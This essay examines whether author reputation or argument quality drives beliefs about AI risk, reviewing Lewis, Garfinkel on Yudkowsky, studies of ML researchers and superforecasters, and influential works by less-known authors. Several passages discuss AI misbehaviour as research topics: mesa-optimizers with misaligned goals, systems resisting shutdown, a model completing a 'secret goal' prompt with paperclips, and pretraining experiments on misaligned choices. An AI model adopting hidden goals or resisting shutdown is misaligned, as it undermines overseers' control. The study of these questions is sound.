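Most alignment essays fall in the middle row of the table. A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but perhaps not whether a training method would produce the kind of system the essay describes. The author's record on similar questions is some evidence about the part the reader can't check. General fame is evidence only if the author earned it by getting such questions right.

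### Lewis's case for trusting the average

Readers observe only their own reading of an argument, which may be wrong, whereas Yudkowsky's diagram treats the argument itself as observed. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes this fallibility central to its case. Lewis, who was researching catastrophic biological risks, thought that people in effective altruism and the rationalist community around LessWrong trusted their own judgment far too much. He argued that, on almost any question, your conviction should count for no more than that of one other person who is equally well placed to judge.

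Lewis gives the example of two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After sharing all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would settle on about 60%. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any reason to think that the other is the one who is mistaken. If Adam gives his own reasons extra weight, he counts them twice, because his 80% already reflects them.

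Likewise, checking an essay screens off its author's reputation only to the extent that readers can trust their own checking. Suppose the reader who checked both steps can tell a sound argument from a flawed one only 80% of the time. After finding the essay sound, that reader should be 88% confident in its conclusion if the author is well known and 79% if not, so a gap of about 9 points remains. If an equally good reader separately finds the essay flawed, the two readings cancel, and confidence returns to 82% and 66%, the levels before either reading.

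Lewis also relies on the fact that an average is usually more accurate than an individual. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has an error about a third as large as a single guess, and the average of a hundred has an error a tenth as large. But people who have read the same authors tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of n guesses is as accurate as the average of

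n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten people are worth about 1.8, and no number of people is ever worth more than two. Lewis knew that agreement counts for less when people haven't reached it independently, and for that reason he gave little weight to the fact that most people believe in God. Alignment has the same difficulty, perhaps badly, if Clarke was right about the ten people.

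A modest person also has to decide whose opinions to average, which Lewis admits can be hard. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would have said that nobody could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have disagreed. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, probably in part because believers are more likely to choose the subject. People who were already worried about AI are likewise more likely to become alignment researchers, so their average may be too pessimistic. An average of all machine-learning researchers would avoid some of that bias by including many people who have never looked at the arguments. Choosing between the two groups requires some judgment of the arguments themselves, which modesty was supposed to make unnecessary.

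Averaging people's estimates can mislead even when everyone is competent and honest. Lewis repeats an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Somebody tosses two coins, and both land heads. You see one coin, I see the other, and we each say that the chance of two heads is one half. The average is one half, but we can now both be certain that both coins landed heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. We can infer this only because we understand how the other person arrived at the number.

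Deferring also distorts the opinions that other people defer to. Suppose Beatrice tells everyone her revised figure of 60%. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, averages all three figures, including Adam's 80%, and also gets 60%. The average of their three original views is only 53%. Charlie's figure is too high because it includes Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis suggests keeping two figures, your credence "by my lights" and your credence after allowing for other people's views, and acting on the second but usually publishing the first, since it is more useful to other people. Publishing the first is close to what Clarke later asked of people who quote timelines, and to what would break a cascade in the 1992 model. Keeping two figures also answers the objection that modest people would never discover anything, because a researcher can pursue an unpopular idea for years while accepting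 that it will probably fail.

Lewis thought his own community dismissed outside experts too easily, while inside it he saw "agreement approaching fawning obeisance to a small set of people". He cited no survey for this, and some of Clarke's later respondents said they had views of their own. Lewis wanted people to defer to a wider and better-chosen group instead.

### Yudkowsky's track record

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that humanity could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. The usual reasons for giving them more weight were that Yudkowsky had developed many of the original arguments and had probably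 spent longer on them than anyone. Garfinkel countered with a list of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team had also begun developing a programming language called Flare, and promised in its announcement that Flare could solve problems no other language realistically could.

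Other examples are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a few programmers with little computing power have a deep insight and build an AI that can rewrite its own code, which then overtakes the rest of the world very quickly. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had defended this scenario with weak reasons, such as how little computer storage the human genome takes up. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps. Garfinkel's last example of this kind was Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments to support the case for AI risk. These arguments start from a theorem that any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. The researcher Rohin Shah objected that they imply much less about real AI systems than they seem to.

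Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, so they are limited evidence about his overall record. Five bad forecasts would be a terrible record out of six but a good one out of a hundred, and the list doesn't include the total number of forecasts Yudkowsky made. It also doesn't compare him with anyone else of similar ambition. Garfinkel notes that Hanson had praised a project called CYC that now looks like a dead end. Still, the list is enough to contradict the claim, which Garfinkel had often heard, that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record.

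In later reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he had not supported his main conclusion well enough. He had listed evidence against relying on Yudkowsky without properly weighing it against the evidence in favour, and said he should have defended the conclusion more fully or left it out. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists about the field's history and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. His examples were the ones that came to mind when he started writing. After comments by Shah and others, he said he would qualify or drop the example about coherence arguments.

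Garfinkel stood by the claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and confident predictions. Some readers had compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that most people of Yudkowsky's age at the time don't found an organisation to prevent the extinction they predict.

Garfinkel also stood by his claim that deference to Yudkowsky shaped many people's views. As evidence, he cited the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity, which he said contained no important new arguments. He couldn't imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as much effect. This comparison is one reader's thought experiment. It is also flawed because part of the news was that Yudkowsky, of all people, had lost hope, so a stranger posting the same words would have been reporting a different fact.

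### Attention or probabilities?

The most detailed reply to Garfinkel came from Richard, an alignment researcher, who agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight but thought the post drew the wrong lesson. He argued that someone who breaks new ground will make bold mistakes, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought that in a field with so many possible ideas, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ones to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the best people to follow for that.

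Richard also thought that scoring forecasts rewards the wrong people. An original thinker usually reports their own impression, while a cautious one reports a figure already adjusted towards everyone else's, which will tend to look better calibrated. If readers then defer to the cautious people, they are relying on people who are already deferring to others, and the field loses the independent impressions that everyone depends on.

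Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but answered that having an idea first doesn't make a person the best judge of how likely it is to be true. If the inventor of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics were still alive, he would not necessarily be the best person to ask whether it is correct. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and overconfidence can lead a person to adopt an idea before others do.

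Richard pointed out that the effective altruism movement had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years, which is stronger evidence than any single forecast. But if many people moved because they trusted him, or trusted others who did, their agreement shows how influential he was and is only weak evidence that he was right. Garfinkel illustrates the difference by imagining that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into the heads of his actual readers. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but we would have just as much reason to trust his judgment.

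Another commenter, Rohin, argued that people who make decisions need probabilities as well as ideas. For example, a funder might be considering work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, the work matters in only one of every 10,000 futures. If the risk from AI is 50%, the work matters in half of them, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. Rohin had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%, and someone else guessed it was nearer 95%. At 95%, the work would matter in one future in 20, so moving to 50% would still make it ten times as valuable.

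Richard replied that funders should give each serious worldview a share of their resources and let its proponents choose what to support, rather than adopt one person's probability for one question. Giving Yudkowsky's worldview a share wouldn't end all work on pandemics, because people with other worldviews would still fund it. This is a sensible way to handle deep disagreement, but someone still has to set the shares. As Rohin pointed out, cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget, and past forecasts are one of the few things that can guide that choice.

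Richard's reply is strongest for a researcher choosing what to read. Reading a wrong idea wastes an afternoon, while missing an important one may set the researcher back years, so a brilliant author who is often wrong deserves attention. But a funder who acts on the same author's probabilities could misdirect millions. In 2017, Lewis had described such people as something like venture capitalists of ideas, right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. Their ideas are worth investigating, but the consensus is usually the safer bet in the meantime, if there is one and its members reached it independently.

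### The disputed forecasts in 2026

The predicted dates for nanotechnology and for the small team's AI had passed without either event before Garfinkel wrote. The 2008 picture of a few programmers in a basement also looks less plausible now, because the leading AI systems of 2026 come from companies with enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating. But Yudkowsky gave no date for his claim about speed. An AI system that took over the work of improving AI could still cause a very sudden jump, so it is too early to say that he was wrong about that.

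Yudkowsky's forecast of near-certain extinction is harder still to score, because it concerns systems more capable than today's, and humanity's survival so far hardly counts against it. At the 2026 summit, 59 leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Garfinkel had put the risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, although the summit's question covered every cause. Most of the leaders' estimates were therefore well above Garfinkel's and well below Yudkowsky's. People who think the risk is tiny are unlikely to attend such a summit, and attendees read many of the same essays, so their answers are weaker evidence than 59 independent ones would be.

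The same group's median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. That is earlier than the 2040 or 2050 that Clarke's respondent remembered from Cotra, and a few years later than the date they remembered from Kokotajlo. The dates may rest on different definitions, and newer opinions can't show whether Cotra or Kokotajlo was the better person to defer to in 2022.

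## How do outsiders respond when they are given the arguments?

The forum users who said they deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky had probably encountered the two writers' reputations along with their arguments. Machine-learning researchers and professional forecasters are a useful comparison because names that are famous in alignment may mean little to them. Several groups have presented the arguments to such outsiders, in writing or in conversation, and recorded their responses. The results concern alignment directly, but no group put different names on the same text.

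### Eight readings and 28 researchers

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, picked authors at random from three large machine-learning conferences and gave them eight written and video introductions to AI safety. About 28 people went through all eight, which took roughly three and a half hours. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

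Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into a ranking. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last.

| Overall rank | Author | Subject | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | How future AI may differ in kind from today's | 3 |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates | What AI researchers think about risk | 7 |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 or 2 |
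| 4–5 | John Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 8 |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell | Why AI could be dangerous | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Current alignment research | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Why alignment could be hard | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Existential risk from power-seeking AI | 4 |

Small differences in this ranking mean little. Steinhardt's average for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. (The calculation ignored the fact that the same people rated both pieces, so a better test might give a different answer.)

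Cotra ranked low even though forum users had named her more often than almost anyone when Clarke and McCaffary asked about AI timelines that October. Trusting someone's forecasts is different from liking one of their essays, but the contrast suggests that her standing among forum users did not extend to machine-learning researchers. It could also mean that people who like such essays are the ones who become forum users.

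The researchers' most common complaints were that the pieces were too philosophical or speculative, lacked empirical evidence and dwelt on fear or extinction. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers, which is the only complaint openly about the author. However, a LessWrong commenter suspected that the others were partly about status too, because people call a stranger's claim "speculative" when they would call it deep if it came from someone they respect. Levy and Sperber discuss this charitable interpretation of respected people, but ratings of this kind can't show how much of it took place.

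The participants could see who had written each piece, and the pieces also differed in many other ways. The popular ones tended to be more technical. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could cause extinction, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue for the danger directly. A researcher might therefore have preferred Steinhardt because he was a colleague, because he wrote like one, or because he made fewer controversial claims.

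Gates's talk does not fit any of these explanations well. Vael Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, not an AI researcher, and the talk presents the case for existential risk, yet it ranked near the top. But it also reported interviews with people much like the audience, and the participants knew that Gates was running the study.

The order of the pieces may also have mattered. Everyone read Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano one after another in the middle, right after Steinhardt, and those three ranked lowest. Tiredness alone can't explain this, because Gates and Schulman came later and ranked higher. But following Steinhardt may have lowered Carlsmith's ratings, and irritation with Carlsmith may have affected Cotra's.

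The researchers seem to have responded to more than the author's standing, since they found Cotra about as informative as Russell and Schulman but agreed with her less. The finance reviewers who saw Vernon Smith's name rated everything about the paper higher, including the figures. If reputation had the same effect here, Cotra's rating for informativeness would probably have been lower too. This is only weak evidence, because so few people took part.

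### Random readings, and a better design

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four short texts: an excerpt from the same Russell essay, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk before and after reading.

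Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but none of the readings clearly changed their beliefs. Beliefs moved slightly towards greater concern, which could have been chance. Readers can evidently find an essay convincing without changing their minds, so the ratings in Gates and Burns's study may be a poor measure of persuasion. Russell came only fourth or fifth in that study, which also shows how much a ranking depends on the other texts included.

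Field had 111 respondents, but only 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if people dropped out evenly. With groups that small, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Because each text again had its own author, random assignment did not separate the effect of the author's name from the effect of the argument.

Separating the effect of reputation from that of argument quality would require an experiment like the one with Smith and his unknown co-author. A well-known machine-learning researcher and a newcomer could together write two versions of an unpublished essay, equal in length, one with a strong argument and one whose crucial step rests on a loose analogy. Judges who did not know who wrote the essay would first confirm that the strong version was better reasoned. Each reader would see one version under one name, and would state their beliefs before reading,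 afterwards and a few months later. Adding a third name, famous only in alignment, would show whether a reputation in the field influences readers outside it.

This would need many more people than anyone has yet recruited. If ratings varied about as much as they did for Steinhardt and Gates, around 150 readers would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two names. Detecting whether the name mattered half a point more for the weak version than for the strong one would take nearly 600. At Field's response rate, that means inviting more than 7,000 people. When the LessWrong commenter proposed swapping the names in Steinhardt and Gates's study, Gates answered that the two of them probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers. Gates still thought the results supported the view that status matters. The results are consistent with that view, but they would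 look much the same if the researchers had cared only about content and tone.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to large machine-learning conferences. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* describes how Gates put two arguments to them in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. The other, essentially instrumental convergence, was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them. The question did not attribute the idea to anyone, so interviewees could respond without connecting it with Bostrom or any other well-known author. They were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid.

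Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. On a separate question, 15% of those who answered said they had done something new at work because of it.

An alignment argument can therefore make an impression on an expert without a famous alignment author presenting it, which is evidence that the arguments have some force apart from the people who made them well known. But in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates thought that being friendly, knowing the subject and having "status markers" such as a Stanford position had probably helped. Gates also thought that the relationship between two people affects how open they are to discussion, separately from the arguments. An interviewer can also answer objections and explain unclear points on the spot,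 which an essay can't.

It is harder to say what the 51% had come to believe, because they weren't asked how much their beliefs had changed or in which direction. Someone who had become more sceptical could have answered yes, as could someone who had only learned that alignment research exists. The same person conducted the interview and asked this question, so some people may have answered yes to be polite. Strangely, none of those who reported taking a new action had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

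At the end of the interview, 24 of the 58 people asked (41%) told Gates they had changed their mind. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If everyone who wasn't asked would have answered no, the figure would be about 25% of all 97 interviewees. People who said they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people).

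Gates's study had no comparison group who had a conversation about something else, so some of its lasting effects may have come from spending an hour thinking about the subject. An interview can affect opinions even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The Ohio State Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a study in which people discussed immigration or tariffs with an AI interviewer for about 14 minutes. They gave more reasons for their views than a control group did, but the interview also influenced those views.

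Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Those who rejected the arguments had less-cited work on average. So the arguments appealed to some people with high standing too. But Gates compared many variables without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so this pattern might not appear in another sample.

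### Newcomers at a public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured beliefs more precisely than Gates did, though only over a single evening. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

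Their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Nearly all the increase came from people who had not already heard a lot about the subject.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
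| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's estimates were not clearly related to their exposure. Afterwards, those with less exposure gave higher estimates. One explanation is that the arguments are good and people with more exposure had already taken them into account. Another is that newcomers trusted the speaker because they didn't know the counterarguments, while people with more background could judge the case for themselves. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which fits either explanation.

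A second group that heard the same talk from an actor or a graduate student would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study had none. Soares was the speaker and also a co-author of the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they answered immediately afterwards, perhaps under some pressure to agree. In the Yale experiment, almost half of the opinion change in favour of trusted sources had disappeared four weeks later. Nobody yet knows how much of the change at Harvard lasted.

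### Eight weeks of argument

A much longer study involved people who already knew the arguments and rejected them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to work together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

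The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were subject experts. All the sceptics had taken part in an earlier tournament that included debates about AI, and at the end of it they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at less than 1%.

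The sceptics read Karnofsky's series on why this century may be unusually important and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Members of the two groups also argued online and in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

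They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move consistently in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

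To test whether the groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side to state the other's best arguments. The sceptics listed instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pace of progress, much as the concerned group did. The concerned group knew that the sceptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought that killing every human would be very hard. People can summarise an argument without fully appreciating it, but after 80 hours it is hard to argue that the sceptics hadn't heard the case.

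This is a problem for anyone who thinks that good arguments alone explain the field's beliefs. The change in the sceptics' median amounts to multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 1.2, but reaching the concerned group's original 25% would have required multiplying them by more than 300. The arguments may be much weaker than many people in alignment think, their force may depend on assumptions that the sceptics didn't share, or they may be sound and still have failed to persuade capable people. The organisers had also chosen these sceptics because a previous round of debate had left them unconvinced, so we can't infer from the study how many outsiders would accept the arguments on first hearing them.

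The authority of well-known authors did not persuade the sceptics either. They saw Karnofsky's name as well as his reasoning, and could question experts from a leading AI company. But superforecasters may not see a grant-maker as an authority on the distant future, just as machine-learning researchers may not have seen Cotra as an authority on their field. The result is therefore better evidence that a reputation influences only some audiences than that it doesn't matter to people who recognise it.

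Differences in outlook could explain why opinions changed so little, even if nobody was biased or misunderstood the arguments. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see AI systems demonstrate dangerous abilities. If people who think like the concerned group are more likely to enter alignment, the field could come to agree on arguments that don't persuade many other people, even if every member had checked the reasons. Their agreement would then be a poor guide to how convincing people in general find the arguments.

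Both groups also said it would be highly informative if their own peers changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because trusted peers would change their minds only if surprising new information had appeared. They acknowledge that participants may instead simply defer to their peers, and that their study could not distinguish the two explanations.

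## Have unknown authors changed the field's thinking?

When a newcomer publishes an essay, people inside the field are in a similar position to the machine-learning researchers and superforecasters, who heard alignment arguments from people whose names may have meant little to them. One clear success by an unknown author would prove that a reputation isn't necessary to influence the field. Three candidates are a 2019 paper by a mostly junior team and two long essays, from 2022 and 2025, by pseudonymous authors. All three influenced later work, but none of the authors was completely unknown.

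### A new problem and fourteen early readers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described a way training can go wrong even when developers have chosen the right objective. Training is a search in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network until it scores well. Most of the resulting networks don't run searches of their own. An image classifier, for example, just labels pictures. But training might produce a network that does search for ways to achieve some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

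That objective may differ from the one used in training. If developers reward a network for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is green in every training maze, the network might learn to look for green things instead. It would get a perfect score in training, then stop at a green wall in the next maze. Inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the training objective, and outer alignment means choosing a good training objective.

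Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally to the paper, and all four were early in their careers. The fifth author, Scott Garrabrant, was already an established researcher at MIRI, which lists the paper on its website. The acknowledgements name fourteen people who gave feedback, including Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Jan Leike, Carl Shulman and Toby Ord. Many influential people in the field had therefore read the paper before it came out. These readers may have improved the argument with their comments, and they may also have told other people about the paper. The record doesn't show which of these contributed more to its success.

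Readers soon rated the paper highly. Hubinger and colleagues also published it as a series of forum posts, starting on 31 May 2019. When LessWrong users voted again on the year's posts, those with at least 1,000 karma ranked the introduction to the series second out of 116, behind a post by Christiano, according to *2019 Review*.

Its vocabulary also caught on. An essay called *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* placed 13th in LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, and its author could expect readers to know both terms in the title.

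The central concept was less settled than the vocabulary. When Daniel Filan asked Hubinger on the podcast AXRP (2021) what optimization is, Hubinger called it "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned several people's attempts. In the answering-machine experiment, this kind of ambiguity let the source influence even careful readers, so the paper's senior supporters could have affected how people interpreted it. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) describes the paper's central idea as an "odd fad" of 2016 about "optimization demons" that people later refurbished and renamed. If that is right, the junior authors were developing an idea that already had an audience.

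### An essay about GPT-3 before ChatGPT

A person using the name janus posted *Simulators* on LessWrong on 2 September 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Earlier alignment writing, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, mostly pictured a powerful AI as an agent that pursues a goal. Janus argued that a language model such as GPT-3 doesn't fit that picture, because it has only learned to predict how a text continues. If someone gives it the start of a story about a smuggler, it will write the plans a smuggler would make, but it won't try to keep the smuggler in the story when the scene changes.

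Janus compared the model to a law of physics, which applies equally to a rock and to an animal looking for food, and has none of the animal's goals. The model is the simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra. A good predictor could simulate characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. This complicates the case for instrumental convergence, because even if a simulated character resisted shutdown, it wouldn't follow that the model has any such aim.

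Janus was not famous but worked in the field. According to *Janus*, a page in an unofficial index of the blog Astral Codex Ten, the blog introduced janus as someone at the alignment start-up Conjecture who had asked to go by a pseudonym. Janus wrote the essay while working there and got comments on drafts from eight people, including Hubinger.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and is one of the best-known bloggers among LessWrong readers, also promoted the essay. Seventeen days after it appeared, he wrote about janus's experiments with GPT, and in January 2023 he devoted a whole post to *Simulators*. Many people probably learned of the idea in Alexander's words and under his name.

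*Simulators* has received about 600 karma, compared with about 900 for Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and nearly as much for Christiano's reply to it. RobertM (2023) reported in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* that it came third in the review's preliminary votes. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists it 15th, after a month of discussion and a second vote. People may have thought less of it after reading the reviews, or the final round may have attracted different voters.

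Some readers objected to the title of janus's essay "Simulators" because language models predict text and probably don't run anything like a step-by-step simulation. Zack Davis agreed, and thought janus should perhaps have picked another word, but said the objection missed the point. In his view, the essay had captured the most surprising development of the past few years. He separated the argument from its wording, as a charitable reader would for a famous author.

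ChatGPT may have helped janus's essay more than any endorsement. From the end of 2022, anyone could ask a language model to play a pirate or a physics teacher and watch it change character, so readers could check the essay's basic observation themselves. Hubinger and his co-authors had no such help in 2019, because nobody could point to a clear example of the systems they were worried about. Of the three cases, theirs had the most senior support, while janus's claim was the easiest to check. This is consistent with the idea that a name matters less when readers can test what the author says, but the cases differ in too many ways to confirm it.

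### Who gets credit for the idea?

In February 2026, three Anthropic researchers published a theory much like janus's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. The paper does not claim the idea is new, and it cites janus and nostalgebraist among several earlier sources. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay skeptical that this approach will make very powerful AI safe, also credits janus with the original work and mentions that janus has collaborated with Anthropic.

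An idea from a pseudonymous forum post had therefore reached a company that could act on it. But the Anthropic researchers also cite Andreas (2022), a 2023 paper that Hubinger co-wrote and work by Shanahan and colleagues, so they might have arrived at the same view without *Simulators*. A citation doesn't establish that the cited author changed anyone's mind. Marks and colleagues write that the model has been useful to them "over the past few years", so they must have held some version of it before nostalgebraist published *the void* only eight months earlier.

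### Seventeen thousand words on Tumblr

nostalgebraist put *the void* on a Tumblr blog in June 2025. It is about the character that AI companies invented when they turned text predictors into chatbots. They asked for an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, but left most of its personality blank. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which has a subsection called "The Void", explains that the character had a job description but no biography. According to nostalgebraist, the model fills the gap with whatever people have written about AI. A good deal of that is fiction and safety research about machines that turn on their makers, so people who write about misaligned AI might be helping to create it.

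Marks and colleagues started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard example in stories and essays about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal, so the model probably learned it from its earlier training text.

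nostalgebraist was even less of a stranger than janus had been. Most of nostalgebraist's early posts on LessWrong were copied from the blog, and *chinchilla's wild implications* had come 24th in the site's 2022 review. Several people asked for *the void* to be posted there too. Hubinger called it a great post and added it himself to the Alignment Forum, where outsiders can't post freely. Sam Marks, who later co-wrote the Anthropic article, praised it in the comments, as did several others. Elsewhere, Kind (2025) called it excellent within three weeks, in *Humans Are Voids Too*, and argued that people's personalities are also less fixed than they think.

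Hubinger and Marks both disagreed with nostalgebraist about the effect of writing about misalignment. Hubinger guessed that such writing might shift the balance between a good and a bad character by "a couple bits", or a factor of about four in the odds. He thought that companies' later training of the character itself was many orders of magnitude more powerful. Another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, replied that training may not neatly add up evidence like this, and that Hubinger's point reduced the worry by at most half.

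Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since tested the question in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several small language models on data that differed only in its text about AI, then gave the models scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9%. Adding documents about misaligned systems raised it to 51%, but only on the subjects those documents covered.

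The benefit of the positive documents survived later training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra documents about misalignment also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. So nostalgebraist seems to have been right that what people write about AI can have lasting effects, and there is also some support for Hubinger's doubt that discussing misalignment does harm. The results are encouraging for nostalgebraist's suggestion, made in the comments on *the void*, that people write more, and more specifically, about the kind of AI they hope to create. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions and models much smaller than the leading ones.

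The experiment lets readers assess part of the argument without considering who made it, but it is weaker evidence that the essay was influential. Tice and colleagues use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" and attribute it to Turner (2025), who had raised the same worry. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also cites *the void* for this worry, but as one of several works.

### What a pseudonym hides

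A pseudonym hides an author's degrees, employer and age, all of which can impress readers, but not what the author has already written. Once an author has published a few good posts under a pseudonym, readers can respond to that name as they would to a real one. Pseudonyms affected votes on the news site that Taylor and colleagues studied.

By 2025, janus was clearly no longer an unknown author. On the Alignment Forum, janus's comment on *the void* scored 65 and Hubinger's scored 23, although janus commented about a month later. Perhaps janus's comment was better, since it was long and had a detailed example. But readers knew that janus had written *Simulators*, so the score can't show how they would have treated the same comment from a stranger.

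The best evidence about unknown authors would come from a person's first publication under a name that nobody recognises. None of the three works quite fits that description. Janus's comes closest, but Janus worked for an employer in the field and received comments on a draft from people who worked in it.

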